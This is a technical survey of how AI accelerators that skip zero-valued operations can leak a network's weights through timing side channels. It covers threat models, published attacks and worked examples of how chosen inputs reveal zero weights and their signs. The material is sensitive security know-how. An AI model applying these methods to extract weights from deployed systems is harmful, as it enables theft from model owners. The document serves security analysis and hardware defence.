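# Timing Side-Channel Leakage of Neural Network Weights in AI Accelerators

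## Neural network weights, accelerators and timing side channels

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication pairs a number derived from the input with a weight, a number the network learned in training. Many companies run this arithmetic on AI accelerators, which are chips, or units inside a processor, that do little else. On some accelerators, the time this arithmetic takes depends on the numbers, so someone who only submits inputs and times the runs may learn something about the weights. Security researchers call such a leak a timing side channel, and they have recovered weights through one in some published experiments.

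The weights are usually the part of a neural network worth stealing. A company can sell the network's outputs without revealing its weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of this kind of leak, cites an estimate that training large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 costs over $100 million. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it.

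### One neuron by hand

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more learned number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function f. For three inputs, the formula that Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, give for this is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. A common choice for f is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

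For example, a neuron with weights 0.5, −1 and 4 and a bias of −0.5 receives the inputs 2, 3 and 1. The products are 1, −3 and 4, which add up to 2. The bias brings the sum to 1.5, and ReLU leaves this unchanged. If the second input rises from 3 to 5, the sum becomes 1 − 5 + 4 − 0.5 = −0.5, so ReLU outputs zero and the neuron is off.

A layer is a set of such neurons working side by side, and its outputs, the activations, are the inputs of the next layer. A layer of 256 neurons with 256 inputs each has 65,536 weights and 256 biases. (Biases are learned numbers too, and "weights" from here on includes them.)

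A network's architecture is the number, type, size and connection of its layers. The developer chooses the layers, and training determines the weights (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). In the example, "three inputs, one neuron, ReLU" is the architecture, and the four numbers 0.5, −1, 4 and −0.5 are the weights. Someone who knows only the architecture cannot reproduce the network's answers. Architectures appear in textbooks and published papers, while the weights of a commercial model often stay on its owner's machines. Six networks that Google ran in its data centres around 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, and networks with billions are now common.

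### A grid of multipliers and its clock

Almost all the work in a layer consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. An accelerator has many small circuits for this step, called processing elements, and runs them all at once. The first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google put into its data centres in 2015, had a 256 by 256 grid of them.

A chip works in steps set by a clock, and each step is called a cycle. The first TPU's clock ran at 700 MHz, or 700 million cycles a second, so each cycle lasted about 1.4 billionths of a second. In each cycle, each of the 65,536 elements could do one multiplication and one addition. That comes to 131,072 operations per cycle, or about 92 trillion a second, the peak speed that Jouppi and colleagues report.

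The grid is a systolic array, in which each element passes numbers to its neighbour every cycle. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) traces the computation cycle by cycle through an N by N grid. The chip first loads one weight into each element, so that the first column holds all the weights of the first neuron. In cycle 1, the top element of that column multiplies the first input by its weight and passes the product down. In cycle 2, the element below multiplies the second input by its own weight, adds the product from above, and passes the sum down. After N cycles, the neuron's complete weighted sum leaves the bottom of the column. Each later column does the same for the next neuron, one cycle behind the column before it.

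This arrangement is attractive because it saves energy. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory uses far more energy than multiplying it, and in a systolic array each number, once fetched, is used in many multiplications. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, puts the reuse at more than a hundredfold. The v6e and TPU7x generations still use 256 by 256 grids, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*.

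Such a grid takes 2N + B cycles to process a batch of B inputs. For N = 256 and B = 200, that is 712 cycles, or about a microsecond. The running time does not depend on the weights. A grid full of zeros and a grid full of large numbers both take 712 cycles, so they cannot be distinguished by timing.

### Number formats

Hardware stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, in one of two main ways. One is floating point, which represents a number with a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, much like scientific notation. For example, −3 is −1.5 × 2¹. The sign bit stores the minus, the exponent field stores the power of two, and the mantissa stores the digits after the leading 1. When the exponent field holds its smallest code, the leading digit is 0 instead of 1, which lets the format represent numbers slightly closer to zero. These numbers are called subnormal, and some processors handle them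 slowly.

The standard single-precision floating-point format uses 32 bits. BF16, which Google's engineers introduced for neural networks, keeps the upper 16: one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It covers nearly the same range as the 32-bit format but has only two or three decimal digits of precision, which is enough for most networks. Google's TPUs multiply BF16 inputs and add up the products in 32 bits.

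The other way is to turn the weights into small integers, a step called quantization. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, describe the usual method, which is to divide every number in a group by a common scale factor, round to the nearest integer, and store the scale. The 8-bit integers in this method run from −127 to 127. The neuron above has 4 as its largest weight, so the scale is 4/127, or about 0.0315. The weight 4 becomes 127, the weight −1 becomes −32, and 0.5 becomes 16, which converts back to 0.504. A weight of 0.01 in the same group would be about 0.3 after division and round to zero, so quantization also produces exact zeros where training left small numbers.

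Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multipliers and less data movement. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the chip's peak speed as 2,307 trillion operations a second in BF16 and exactly twice that in an 8-bit floating-point format. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that 4-bit floating point doubles throughput again. Developers commonly train in BF16 and then run the finished network in 8 or 4 bits.

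The weight format greatly affects running time, but this reveals very little about the weights because every weight in a layer has the same format and the vendor often advertises it. Timing can leak the weights only if running time differs between two networks with the same architecture and format.

### Why designers skip zeros

Neural networks contain many zeros, and multiplying by zero is wasted work because adding the product to a running sum doesn't change it. The share of zeros among weights or activations is called sparsity. ReLU creates zeros by setting every negative sum to zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2018) note in *Eyeriss v2*, a design for an accelerator in mobile devices, that more than 90% of the activations in deep layers can be zero. Developers also create zeros by pruning, which means deliberately setting the least important weights to zero. In some networks, they can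 prune up to 90% of the weights without much harm.

Hardware can exploit a zero by gating or by skipping. Gating switches the multiplier off for one cycle, which saves energy but not time. Skipping moves on to the next pair of nonzero numbers, which saves the cycle as well. Papers do not always use these labels reliably. *FPGA Co-Design for Efficient N:M Sparse and Quantized Model Inference* (2025) describes a processing element that checks whether each incoming weight is zero and, if so, omits the multiplication. The paper calls this zero-skipping, but the element as described still spends the cycle passing its numbers to its neighbours.

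Real skipping is harder to build, because the chip has to find the next nonzero number without spending time on the zeros in between. The first TPU's designers left it out to finish sooner and wrote that sparsity would "have high priority in future designs". Nvidia's A100 and H100 graphics processors (GPUs) support a more regular form of skipping. When exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, their matrix units can skip those two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this doubles throughput, with a quality loss typically under 1% in large models.

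Designers have good reasons to want these savings, but the savings deserve security scrutiny because saving a cycle whenever a weight is zero makes a chip's running time depend on the weights.

### Kocher's attack on cryptographic keys

Cryptographers have already met this problem. A side channel is any route, other than the intended output, by which a computation gives away a secret. Examples are the power a chip draws, the radio waves it emits, the pattern of its memory accesses, and the time it takes. Kocher's 1996 paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, is the classic demonstration for timing and showed how to find a whole secret key from running times.

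The systems Kocher attacked raise a known number y to a secret power x, the key, and keep the remainder after division by a public number n. The simplest program for this goes through the key one bit at a time:

```
result = 1
for each bit of the key, from the left:
    if the bit is 1:
        result = result × y   (remainder mod n)
    output = result
    result = result × result  (remainder mod n)
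return output
```

A key bit of 0 requires one multiplication, the squaring, and a key bit of 1 requires two. The four-bit key 1011 therefore takes seven multiplications and the key 1000 takes five. On the 120-MHz Pentium that Kocher used, one such multiplication with 512-bit numbers took 1,168 microseconds on average, so the running times for the two keys would differ by more than two milliseconds.

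That difference alone reveals how many 1s the key contains, but not where they are. For example, 1011 and 1110 both take seven operations. The timing leaks more than this count because a multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and the attacker knows y.

An attacker who already knows the first few bits of the key can use them and y to compute the intermediate result, and so the exact multiplication that comes next if the next bit is 1. Kocher imagines a machine on which a few of these multiplications are extremely slow. The attacker looks for values of y that would make the next multiplication slow. If the whole run is fast for such a value, the machine never did that multiplication, and the bit is 0. If the run is slow every time, the bit is probably 1. The attacker can then reuse the same timings to find the next bit.

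On a real machine the differences are small and statistics have to do the work. The total time T of a run is the sum of the times for all w bits of the key plus some measurement error e. If the attacker guesses the first b bits correctly and subtracts the time those steps should have taken, less variation is left over from one run to the next. The variance of the remainder is

Var(e) + (w − b) · Var(t)

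where Var(t) is the variance of the time for one bit. Each correct bit takes away one Var(t). A wrong bit makes the attacker subtract times that have nothing to do with what the machine did, which adds variance instead. The attacker keeps whichever guess leaves the smaller spread.

Kocher tried this on 5,000 timed runs with a 256-bit key, in groups of 250. The correct guess left the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88%. Any single step is well short of certain, but mistakes are easy to catch because every prediction after a wrong bit fails to match. The attacker can then go back and try the other value. The attack took only about four times as much computation as the victim's own work.

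The attack works only if the key stays the same from run to run, the attacker knows the inputs and roughly how the program works, and the timings are fairly precise. A deployed neural network meets the first condition because its weights stay fixed while its inputs change. The first cause of uneven timing on Kocher's list is "performance optimizations to bypass unnecessary operations", and skipping zeros fits this description.

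The parallel with Kocher's timing attack on cryptographic keys has limits. A key is a short string of bits, while a network has millions or billions of weights, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the leakage can vary with the layer and the input. Kocher's attack also targeted a loop that processed the key one bit at a time. An accelerator processes thousands of weights in the same cycle, so their effects on the total time may be hard to separate.

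### Why encryption does not hide the time

Encryption protects weights on a disk, in memory or on the way to the chip, but it does not hide the time a chip saves by skipping weights that are zero. An ordinary multiplier cannot work with encrypted numbers, so the chip has to decrypt each weight before using it. A chip that skips zeros therefore skips the same weights, and saves the same number of cycles, as it would without encryption.

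Other side channels have already bypassed encryption in this way. Mohammadi and colleagues describe work in which researchers reconstructed the architecture and weights of an encrypted network by watching how an accelerator accessed its memory. That attack required observing memory traffic, and attacks through power or radio emissions often require a probe near the chip. Measuring timing can require much less access. In the easiest case, an attacker only needs to send an input and time the response.

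## The attacker who chooses inputs and measures time

A threat model lists what an attacker can do, see and know. In a pure timing attack on a neural network, the attacker chooses the inputs and measures how long each run takes. They usually know the network's architecture and the type of hardware, and they may see the outputs. They have no copy of the weights, no probe on the chip and no administrator rights on the machine. Many published timing attacks give the attacker more access or knowledge than this, and often rely heavily on it.

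### Inputs, outputs and prior knowledge

An attacker who chooses the inputs can learn about individual weights from the total running time. Suppose a chip skips every multiplication in which either number is zero, and one neuron has the weights 0.5, 0 and 4. When all three inputs are nonzero, the chip does two multiplications, so the attacker can tell from the running time that one weight is zero, but not which one. The attacker can then set each input to zero in turn. Setting the first or third to zero shortens the run by one multiplication, but setting the second to zero doesn't change the time, because the chip was already skipping that multiplication. The second weight must therefore be zero.

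An attacker has this direct control only over the first layer, because later layers receive activations. *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (Gongye, Fei and Wahl) recovers a network one layer at a time. The attacker can submit any numbers, including those very close to zero, which the method needs. An interface that accepts only ordinary images would rule out such inputs. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) recovers weights from small processors of the kind used in wearable devices, and limits the attacker to whole numbers from 0 to 255, a common format for image data.

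Some attacks need the network's outputs as well as timing. In the attack by Gongye and colleagues, timing reveals the magnitude of each weight and which of a neuron's weights share a sign, but the attacker must observe the network's final output to learn which weights are positive. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need outputs. It targets a network running on AMX, a matrix multiplier inside Intel's server processors, and assumes that the owner has already added noise to the outputs or rounded them.

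An attacker almost always needs to know a network's architecture to extract its weights. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through physical measurements, found that every method for extracting weights either recovered the architecture first or took it as known. Assuming it is known is often reasonable, since many commercial networks are modified versions of published ones. An attacker who also knows the type of chip can buy one, run their own networks on it, and learn how running time varies. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) relies on this and points out that large cloud services publish their hardware specifications.

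### Whole runs, layers and single operations

An attacker may be able to time a whole run, each layer or each operation, and this resolution greatly affects how much one run can reveal. In a network of ten layers with 65,536 weights each, a run gives one measurement if the attacker can time only the whole run and ten if they can time each layer. If they can time every multiplication, and the processor does one at a time, a run gives 655,360 measurements, one for each weight.

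Anyone who can send a request can time a whole run. *Time to Leak*, by Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, uses such times to attack networks on edge accelerators, chips for devices outside the data centre. Layer times are harder to get because a service normally responds only after the last layer has finished. Gongye and colleagues assume that their attacker can time the layers precisely, and suggest doing so by analysing the program's cache accesses or inspecting a recording of the chip's power use. Both methods require much more access than a query interface and a clock. The assumption matters because one slow operation adds only about 114 cycles on their test processor, and an attacker who could time only the whole run would have to separate that from the variation in all the other layers.

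To time single operations, Maji and colleagues put a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's power supply line and recorded the current with an oscilloscope at 250 million samples a second. Multiplications, additions and ReLU each leave a distinct shape in the recording, so the attacker can see where each one starts and ends. The researchers also kept the chip's other units idle and used a trigger signal to mark the beginning and end of the computation. Their method derives the weights from the durations of the operations, but it needs the power recording to find those durations.

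An attacker can use administrator rights instead of the probe. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) attack networks inside Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret even from the operating system. Their attacker controls the operating system and interrupts the program after nearly every instruction, which gives a long series of instruction times. The researchers recovered architectures from these times with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library, but did not try to recover weights. A dishonest cloud provider could mount this attack on a customer's network, but an ordinary user of the service could not.

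On a large accelerator, where thousands of multiplications share each cycle, nobody can time a single one.

### Remote clients, neighbouring programs and device owners

The attacker's position determines how much noise gets into the measurements. A remote client sends requests over a network and times the responses. Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBleed*, study such a client, who uses only the returned label and the delay. The client targets private facts that the service looks up about a person, such as a surgical procedure in a hospital record, rather than the weights. Different facts produce different numbers of zeros inside the neural network and change its running time by 20,000 to 30,000 cycles.

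An attacker whose program runs on the same machine as the victim avoids network noise. The attacker in *THOR* is a program without special privileges. It has its own memory, may run on a different core from the victim, and sends inputs through the same interface as any other client. Cloud customers often share machines, so an attacker can realistically be in this position.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) describes three attackers who exploit the same timing leak in Intel's AMX matrix unit. The first queries a service remotely and times the responses. The second times the responses to somebody else's requests by watching network packets, and cannot choose the inputs. The third runs a program on the same core as the neural network and times its own matrix multiplications. Slow multiplications mean that the neural network has not used the matrix unit recently. The attackers try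 to learn whether an example was in the training data or which part of a large neural network handled an input, but none of them obtains the weights.

A pure timing attack is most useful to someone who cannot touch the machine. Someone who holds the device can measure time with the least noise, but they often have better options. Maji and colleagues give the example of a fitness tracker with a network that classifies heart signals. Its owner can run the network as often as they like, but a person who can open the tracker can also attach a probe, and would have little reason to use timing alone. Computer Architecture Today, a computing research blog, describes physical measurements as the main threat to such devices. In shared clouds, attackers more often exploit caches, memory accesses and the switching of a GPU between users.

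### Attacks that resemble timing attacks

Power and electromagnetic measurements record a signal from the chip itself. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the signal should change over many inputs if the guess is right, and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements. This can work even on a chip whose running time never varies. Horváth and colleagues assume that the attacker is near the hardware and has an identical device to practise on. *Kraken* (2026) uses such measurements to extract weights from code that runs on Tensor Cores, the dedicated matrix units in Nvidia GPUs, and also explores measuring from further away.

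Some work combines power analysis with timing. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) recounts an attack that used timing to identify the activation function and power analysis to recover the weights and biases. *Guess My Weight* (2026), which is about recovering weights from physical measurements, also cites timing as a source of information about activation functions. This evidence does not show that timing alone can reveal weights.

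Cache attacks also rely on timing, but the attacker mostly times their own memory accesses. The attacker fills a shared cache with data, lets the victim run, and reads the data again. A slow read means the victim pushed that data out of the cache, which shows which memory the victim used. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) uses this to work out the sizes of the matrices in a network. For VGG, it narrowed more than 10³⁵ possible architectures to 16. Making every multiplication take the same time would not have prevented this leak.

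Some attacks that observe an accelerator's memory traffic are also called timing attacks. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) describe theirs as exploiting "memory and timing side-channels", and they also obtained information about the weights when the accelerator left zeros out of this traffic. *NeuroPlug* (2024) attributes their recovery of the architecture to access patterns and the volume of traffic. *Neural ORAM* describes the attacker in this set-up as the user, who runs the device but cannot see inside the processor. According to *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Hua and colleagues took their measurements through a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit they had added themselves. A remote client has no comparable access to the memory traffic.

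Finally, an attacker can copy a network from its outputs alone by training a new network to give the same answers. Duddu and colleagues add timing to this approach. The total running time rises with the number of layers, so the attacker can use it to infer the network's depth and narrow the search for a similar architecture. The attacker then trains a substitute on the target's outputs. The substitute's weights come from this training, not from the timing measurements. Its accuracy came within 5% of the target's.

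### What each attack assumed

The table compares attacks that their authors describe as timing attacks or that depend heavily on measured times.

| Study | Attacker's position | What the attacker times | What else the attacker needs | What the attack seeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gongye and colleagues | Any position that gives layer times | Each layer | Cache or power traces to get those times; final outputs; architecture | All weights |
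| Maji and colleagues | Holds the device | Each operation | Power recording; architecture | Weights and private inputs |
| Dizani and colleagues | Program on the same server | Whole response | Knowledge of the hardware; a one-layer network | Which weights are zero |
| Duddu and colleagues | Client of a cloud service | Whole run | Outputs; the same processor; knowledge of the kind of training data | Depth, then a substitute network |
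| Asher and colleagues | Remote client | Whole response | Returned labels; data on similar people | Private facts about a person |
| Kalyanapu and colleagues | Remote, or on the same core | Whole response, or the attacker's own operations | Knowledge of the software library | Training examples and internal routing |
| Park and colleagues | Controls the operating system | Each instruction | Administrator rights; the library's version and program file | Architecture |
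| Hua and colleagues | Runs the device | Memory accesses | A view of memory traffic | Architecture and information about weights |
| *Timing Black-Box Attacks* | User of an embedded device | Processing time | No output probabilities | Inputs that fool the network |

Only Dizani and colleagues try to recover weights from chosen inputs and whole-response times alone, and they find which weights are zero but not the values of the others. *Timing Black-Box Attacks* also relies on processing time alone, but uses it to make small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. The two attacks in the table that recover full weight values, by Gongye and colleagues and by Maji and colleagues, need finer timing than a client can get from a response.

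Those two attacks are still relevant to a remote attacker because they show that the running time of certain arithmetic contains enough information to work out a weight. Whether a client could extract the same information from total times depends largely on noise.

### How many runs the attacker needs

Running times vary even if the input and the weights stay the same. An attacker deals with this by running each input many times and comparing the averages. Let D be the true gap in running time between two inputs, and let s be the standard deviation of a single run, a measure of how widely the times spread. After n runs, the average for one input has a standard error of s/√n, which is its typical distance from the true mean. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For the gap to equal z standard errors,

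D = z · s · √(2/n)

which gives the number of runs for each input:

n = 2(zs/D)²

A common choice is z = 3, because noise alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 370 comparisons. If s is 10,000 cycles, detecting a gap of 100 cycles requires 2 × (30,000/100)² = 180,000 runs of each input, while a gap of 20,000 cycles requires only five (4.5 rounded up). Because the ratio is squared, a gap half as large needs four times as many runs.

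If each of the 65,536 weights in a layer needs one comparison between two inputs, a gap of 100 cycles means about 23.6 billion runs, which take about nine months at a thousand runs a second. A gap of 20,000 cycles reduces the time to 11 minutes. An attacker can also reduce the work by using the same runs to test many weights, much as Kocher reused one set of timings for every bit of a key.

Three standard errors may not be enough for so many decisions. An attacker deciding between "no gap" and "a gap of D" would naturally set the threshold at D/2, which is only 1.5 standard errors from either value. Noise pushes the measured difference across that threshold about 6.7% of the time, which would produce about 4,400 mistakes in 65,536 decisions. Raising z to 6 cuts this to about 90 mistakes but needs four times as many runs.

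Measurements by Kalyanapu and colleagues fit the formula well. They timed responses over a single network hop on a busy production network and found a spread of about 30,000 cycles. With 1,000 runs for each of two cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1,340 cycles. An older kind of Intel processor unit produces a gap of 150 cycles, roughly a ninth of the standard error, which they could not detect. AMX can produce a gap of 20,000 cycles, about 15 standard errors, which they could still see clearly. By the formula, detecting the smaller gap would take 720,000 runs of each input, and detecting the larger one would take 41.

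The ratio D/s is called Cohen's d, and Asher and colleagues report it for networks of different sizes. In their smallest network, with 336 weights, d was 0.0115, and guesses between two groups based on timing were right 50.14% of the time, barely better than chance. In their largest, with about a million weights, d was 4.78 and the guesses were right 99.37% of the time. However, adding layers beyond the fifth weakened the signal. These figures concern hidden facts about people, so they do not show that bigger networks leak their weights more easily. An input can affect more multiplications in a larger network, but changing one weight may still affect only a few.

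### Networks, batches and other users

When noise sources are independent, the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If the machine contributes 10,000 cycles and the network connection 30,000, the total is √(10,000² + 30,000²), or about 31,600. The attacker would gain little from a quieter machine, but moving onto the same server would remove the network noise and cut the number of runs needed to about a tenth.

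On a real network, delays come from congestion, firewalls and other people's traffic. Kalyanapu and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations of remote attacks often kept other users' traffic off the network. This can make a timing gap of a few hundred cycles look much easier to exploit than it would be in practice.

Batching can add more noise. Many services process requests from several users together to use the hardware more efficiently. Suppose a request waits between zero and one millisecond for its batch to start, with every delay equally likely. On a 2 GHz processor, a millisecond is 2 million cycles, and the waiting time alone has a standard deviation of about 577,000 cycles. Detecting even a gap of 20,000 cycles would then take 15,000 runs of each input, and detecting a gap of 100 cycles would take 600 million. On a chip that skips zeros, the other inputs in the batch also affect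 the running time.

A service that lets one client fill a batch can make the timing difference easier to measure. If an input saves 100 cycles and the client submits 200 copies of it in one request, the total saving could reach 20,000 cycles, if the chip saves that time on every copy. With a timing spread of 10,000 cycles, the attacker would need five such requests instead of 180,000 requests with one copy each.

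Other users add noise by competing for the processor and its memory. Mohammadi and colleagues also list hardware scheduling, compiler optimizations and changes in number format within a network as sources of irregular timing. Some of this noise changes slowly. If a server is busier in the afternoon, an attacker who times one input in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake the change in load for a leak. Alternating between the two inputs largely avoids this.

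Repeating a measurement does not remove error that depends on the input itself. For example, an image of mostly zeros compresses to a smaller file, so it may arrive and decode faster than an ordinary image. This timing difference would appear even on an accelerator that takes the same number of cycles for every set of weights.

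## When an accelerator's running time depends on its weights

Almost every accelerator's running time varies with something, so the leak needs an exact definition. Let T(x, W) be the number of cycles a chip needs to run a network with weights W on an input x. The chip's design is free of parameter-dependent timing if

T(x, W) = T(x, W′)

for every input x and every two sets of weights W and W′ of the same shape, meaning the same architecture and number format. A single input on which two weight sets take different times is enough to show that a design leaks. How much an attacker can learn from the difference is a separate question.

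### Comparing two runs

Checking this equality requires comparing two runs. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (Deutschmann, Müller et al., 2023) uses the same kind of comparison. It divides a circuit's signals into control, such as "start" and "result ready", and data, such as the numbers to multiply. Hardware is data-oblivious if its control outputs depend only on its control inputs. Two runs that begin in the same internal state and receive the same control inputs must therefore produce the same control outputs in every cycle, whatever the data. Researchers can try to prove this from a chip's design files. *Security Risks in AI Accelerators* (Ali, Deutschmann et al., 2025) applies formal verification to model theft.

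Data-obliviousness is stricter than the equality above. It also covers a network's inputs, so a chip whose running time depends on the inputs isn't data-oblivious, even if the weights have no effect. It also applies to every cycle, while T is a total. Suppose W makes one layer five cycles slower than W′ does and the next layer five cycles faster. The totals match, but an attacker who can time each layer can tell the two networks apart. Whether a design leaks therefore depends on the timing resolution, so T should stand for whatever times the attacker can observe.

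The runs being compared must start in the same state because a chip's recent activity can affect its speed. Intel's AMX unit, for example, runs its first multiplications more slowly after a period without work. If only one of two runs starts with the unit idle, the difference in their times may have nothing to do with the weights.

On a real machine, even identical runs take different times. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore times many runs on each of two inputs and counts any statistical difference between the two sets of times as a leak. The same test works for weights if the input stays fixed and the weights change.

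Engineers usually call a design that passes such tests "constant-time". Deutschmann and colleagues point out that the name can mislead, because the running time may vary as long as it depends only on public information.

### Shape, inputs and weights

Running time can depend on a network's shape, on its inputs and on its weights, and each dependence exposes something different.

Running time almost unavoidably depends on a layer's shape, since a larger layer needs more work. Duddu and colleagues found that the time for a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input, rises linearly with the number of multiplications. Running time can also depend on the number format. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a chip for networks that control robots. The chip spends most of its time loading weights from memory, so its running time scales with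 the number of bits per weight. In simulation, a run took 14 to 20% longer than the minimum time needed to read the data from memory, whatever the format.

None of this breaks the equality, because W and W′ have the same shape, but it can still expose an architecture the owner wanted to keep secret. *NeuroPlug* summarises HuffDuff, an attack on accelerators that exploit zeros. HuffDuff targets convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. The filter needs fewer multiplications at the image's edge, and the attack combines this effect with timing to work out the filter's dimensions.

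When running time depends on the input, it can expose a user's private data. Maji and colleagues timed a network that skips multiplications by zero and could tell which input pixels were zero. This let them recover recognisable images of handwritten digits, which are mostly blank, but the method does not work on general images.

A chip's timing can depend on inputs alone, on weights alone, or on both. Attacks on weights are easiest when it depends on both, because the attacker can then change the inputs to single out particular weights.

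### Three ways to skip a zero

Five design features can make a chip's running time depend on the weights: skipping operations on zeros, arithmetic whose duration varies with its operands, branching on values, weight compression that changes memory traffic, and clock or power control that responds to the workload. Skipping zeros is the simplest, but its effect depends on which zeros the chip skips.

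For example, a neuron might have the weights 0.5, 0, −0.3 and 0, and run on a chip that needs 10 cycles of fixed overhead plus one cycle for each multiplication it performs. The attacker knows these timings. They set one input to 1 and the other three to 0, time the run, and repeat for each input.

| The chip skips a multiplication if | The four running times, in cycles | What the attacker learns about the weights |
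|---|---|---|
| Either number is zero | 11, 10, 11, 10 | The position of every zero |
| The weight is zero | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Two of the four weights are zero |
| The input is zero | 11, 11, 11, 11 | Nothing |

If the chip skips a multiplication whenever either number is zero, as in the earlier example with three weights, only the multiplication under test remains, and it takes a cycle only if its weight is nonzero.

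If the chip checks only the weights, it does the same two multiplications for every input. The attacker learns only that two of the four weights are nonzero, which leaves six possible patterns, and no choice of input can narrow them down. In a layer of 65,536 weights, the pattern of zeros could hold up to 65,536 bits of information, while the number of zeros holds at most about 16 bits.

If the chip checks only the inputs, this neuron's running time is the same for all weights. The next layer can still leak information about those weights, because its inputs are activations that depend on them. Suppose the neuron has a bias of zero, uses ReLU, and passes its activation to 100 neurons in the next layer. When the attacker sets the first input to 1, the sum is 0.5, so the activation is nonzero and the next layer does 100 multiplications with it. When the attacker sets the third input to 1, the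 sum is −0.3, so ReLU outputs zero and the next layer skips all 100. Ignoring everything else in the next layer, the four running times are 111, 11, 11 and 11 cycles.

The attacker then repeats the test with −1 in place of 1. Now only the third input produces a positive sum, and the times are 11, 11, 111 and 11. Together, the two tests show that the first weight is positive, the third is negative, and the other two are zero. Skipping zero inputs revealed both which weights are zero and the signs of the others, although the skipping in the first layer itself revealed nothing. A real layer has many neurons, so the total time would show roughly how many of them are on, but not which ones. Asher and colleagues attribute the leak of private facts they studied to the same combination of ReLU and zero-skipping.

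Recent chips skip zeros in these ways. Zhuge, Partzsch and Mayr (2026), in *A Low-Power Sparse Convolution Accelerator with Idle-First-Task-Assignment for Edge Vision*, built a 16-nanometre chip for battery-powered cameras that skips zeros among both weights and activations. It stores each block of numbers with a bitmap, one bit per position, in which 1 marks a nonzero value. The chip compares the bitmaps for the weights and the activations to find which pairs need multiplying. In simulation, the design ran a pruned version of VGG16, an image-recognition network, 6.5 times as fast as a dense accelerator. Pruning had set 68% of the network's weights to zero. Zero activations and the chip's scheduling also contributed to the speedup, so it does not measure the effect of the weights alone.

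*A Holistic and Open-Source Approach to Efficient, Secure and Reliable AI Hardware* (Sotiropoulos, Frombach and colleagues, 2026) describes two add-on units for small processors. Both units skip zero weights but not zero inputs. One detects zero weights at run time and skips their multiplications. The other handles weights that are zero in whole blocks, using a few bits in each block to record how many of the following weights the program can skip. The units make networks run up to five times as fast. Timing either unit would reveal how much work the weights need, but zeros in the input would not help an attacker locate the zero weights.

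Commercial data-centre hardware may also use a mechanism like zero-skipping. Dizani and colleagues found that multiplication times on Intel's AMX unit depend on the share of zeros.

### When parallel units wait for the slowest

The four-weight example assumes that the chip does one multiplication at a time, so the total is a sum and every skipped multiplication shortens it. Most accelerators have many lanes, each doing its own multiplications at the same time. If every lane has to wait for the slowest before the next round of work starts, the running time is

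T = c + Σ (time of the slowest lane in each round)

where c is the fixed overhead. Within a round, the time follows the maximum and not the sum.

Suppose four neurons have four weights each, of which 2, 4, 1 and 3 are nonzero, and all the inputs are nonzero. A chip with one lane needs 10 cycles plus one for each of the 10 nonzero weights, or 20 in total. A chip with a lane for each neuron needs 10 + 4 = 14 cycles, because all the lanes wait for the second neuron. On this second chip, the time would still be 14 cycles if the first neuron had any number of nonzero weights from zero to four.

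Each of the four neurons can have between zero and four nonzero weights, so there are 625 possible combinations of counts. A running time of 20 cycles on the one-lane chip is consistent with 68 of them, and 14 cycles on the four-lane chip is consistent with 369.

Testing one input at a time helps less than before, because all four neurons receive the same input. The four-lane chip takes 10 cycles if all four weights on that input are zero, and 11 otherwise. If half the weights are zero at random, all four are zero for one input in 16. With 256 lanes, the chance that all the weights on an input are zero would be about two in a trillion, even in a network with 90% of its weights pruned.

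Waiting hides less when each lane has a different input. *BRIM* (Manjunath, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies accelerators of this kind that also use variable-length arithmetic. An ordinary accelerator's full-width multipliers finish in one cycle whatever the numbers are. A bit-serial accelerator builds up the product from smaller pieces and can skip the pieces that are zero. In binary, 7 is 111, 8 is 1000 and 5 is 101. With one step for each pair of 1s, multiplying 7 by 5 takes 3 × 2 = 6 steps, and multiplying 8 by 5 takes 1 × 2 = 2. (BRIM uses an encoding that also allows subtraction, so 7 becomes 8 − 1 and multiplying it by 5 takes four steps.) Such a chip can leak more than the positions of zero weights, because nonzero weights also differ in how long they take.

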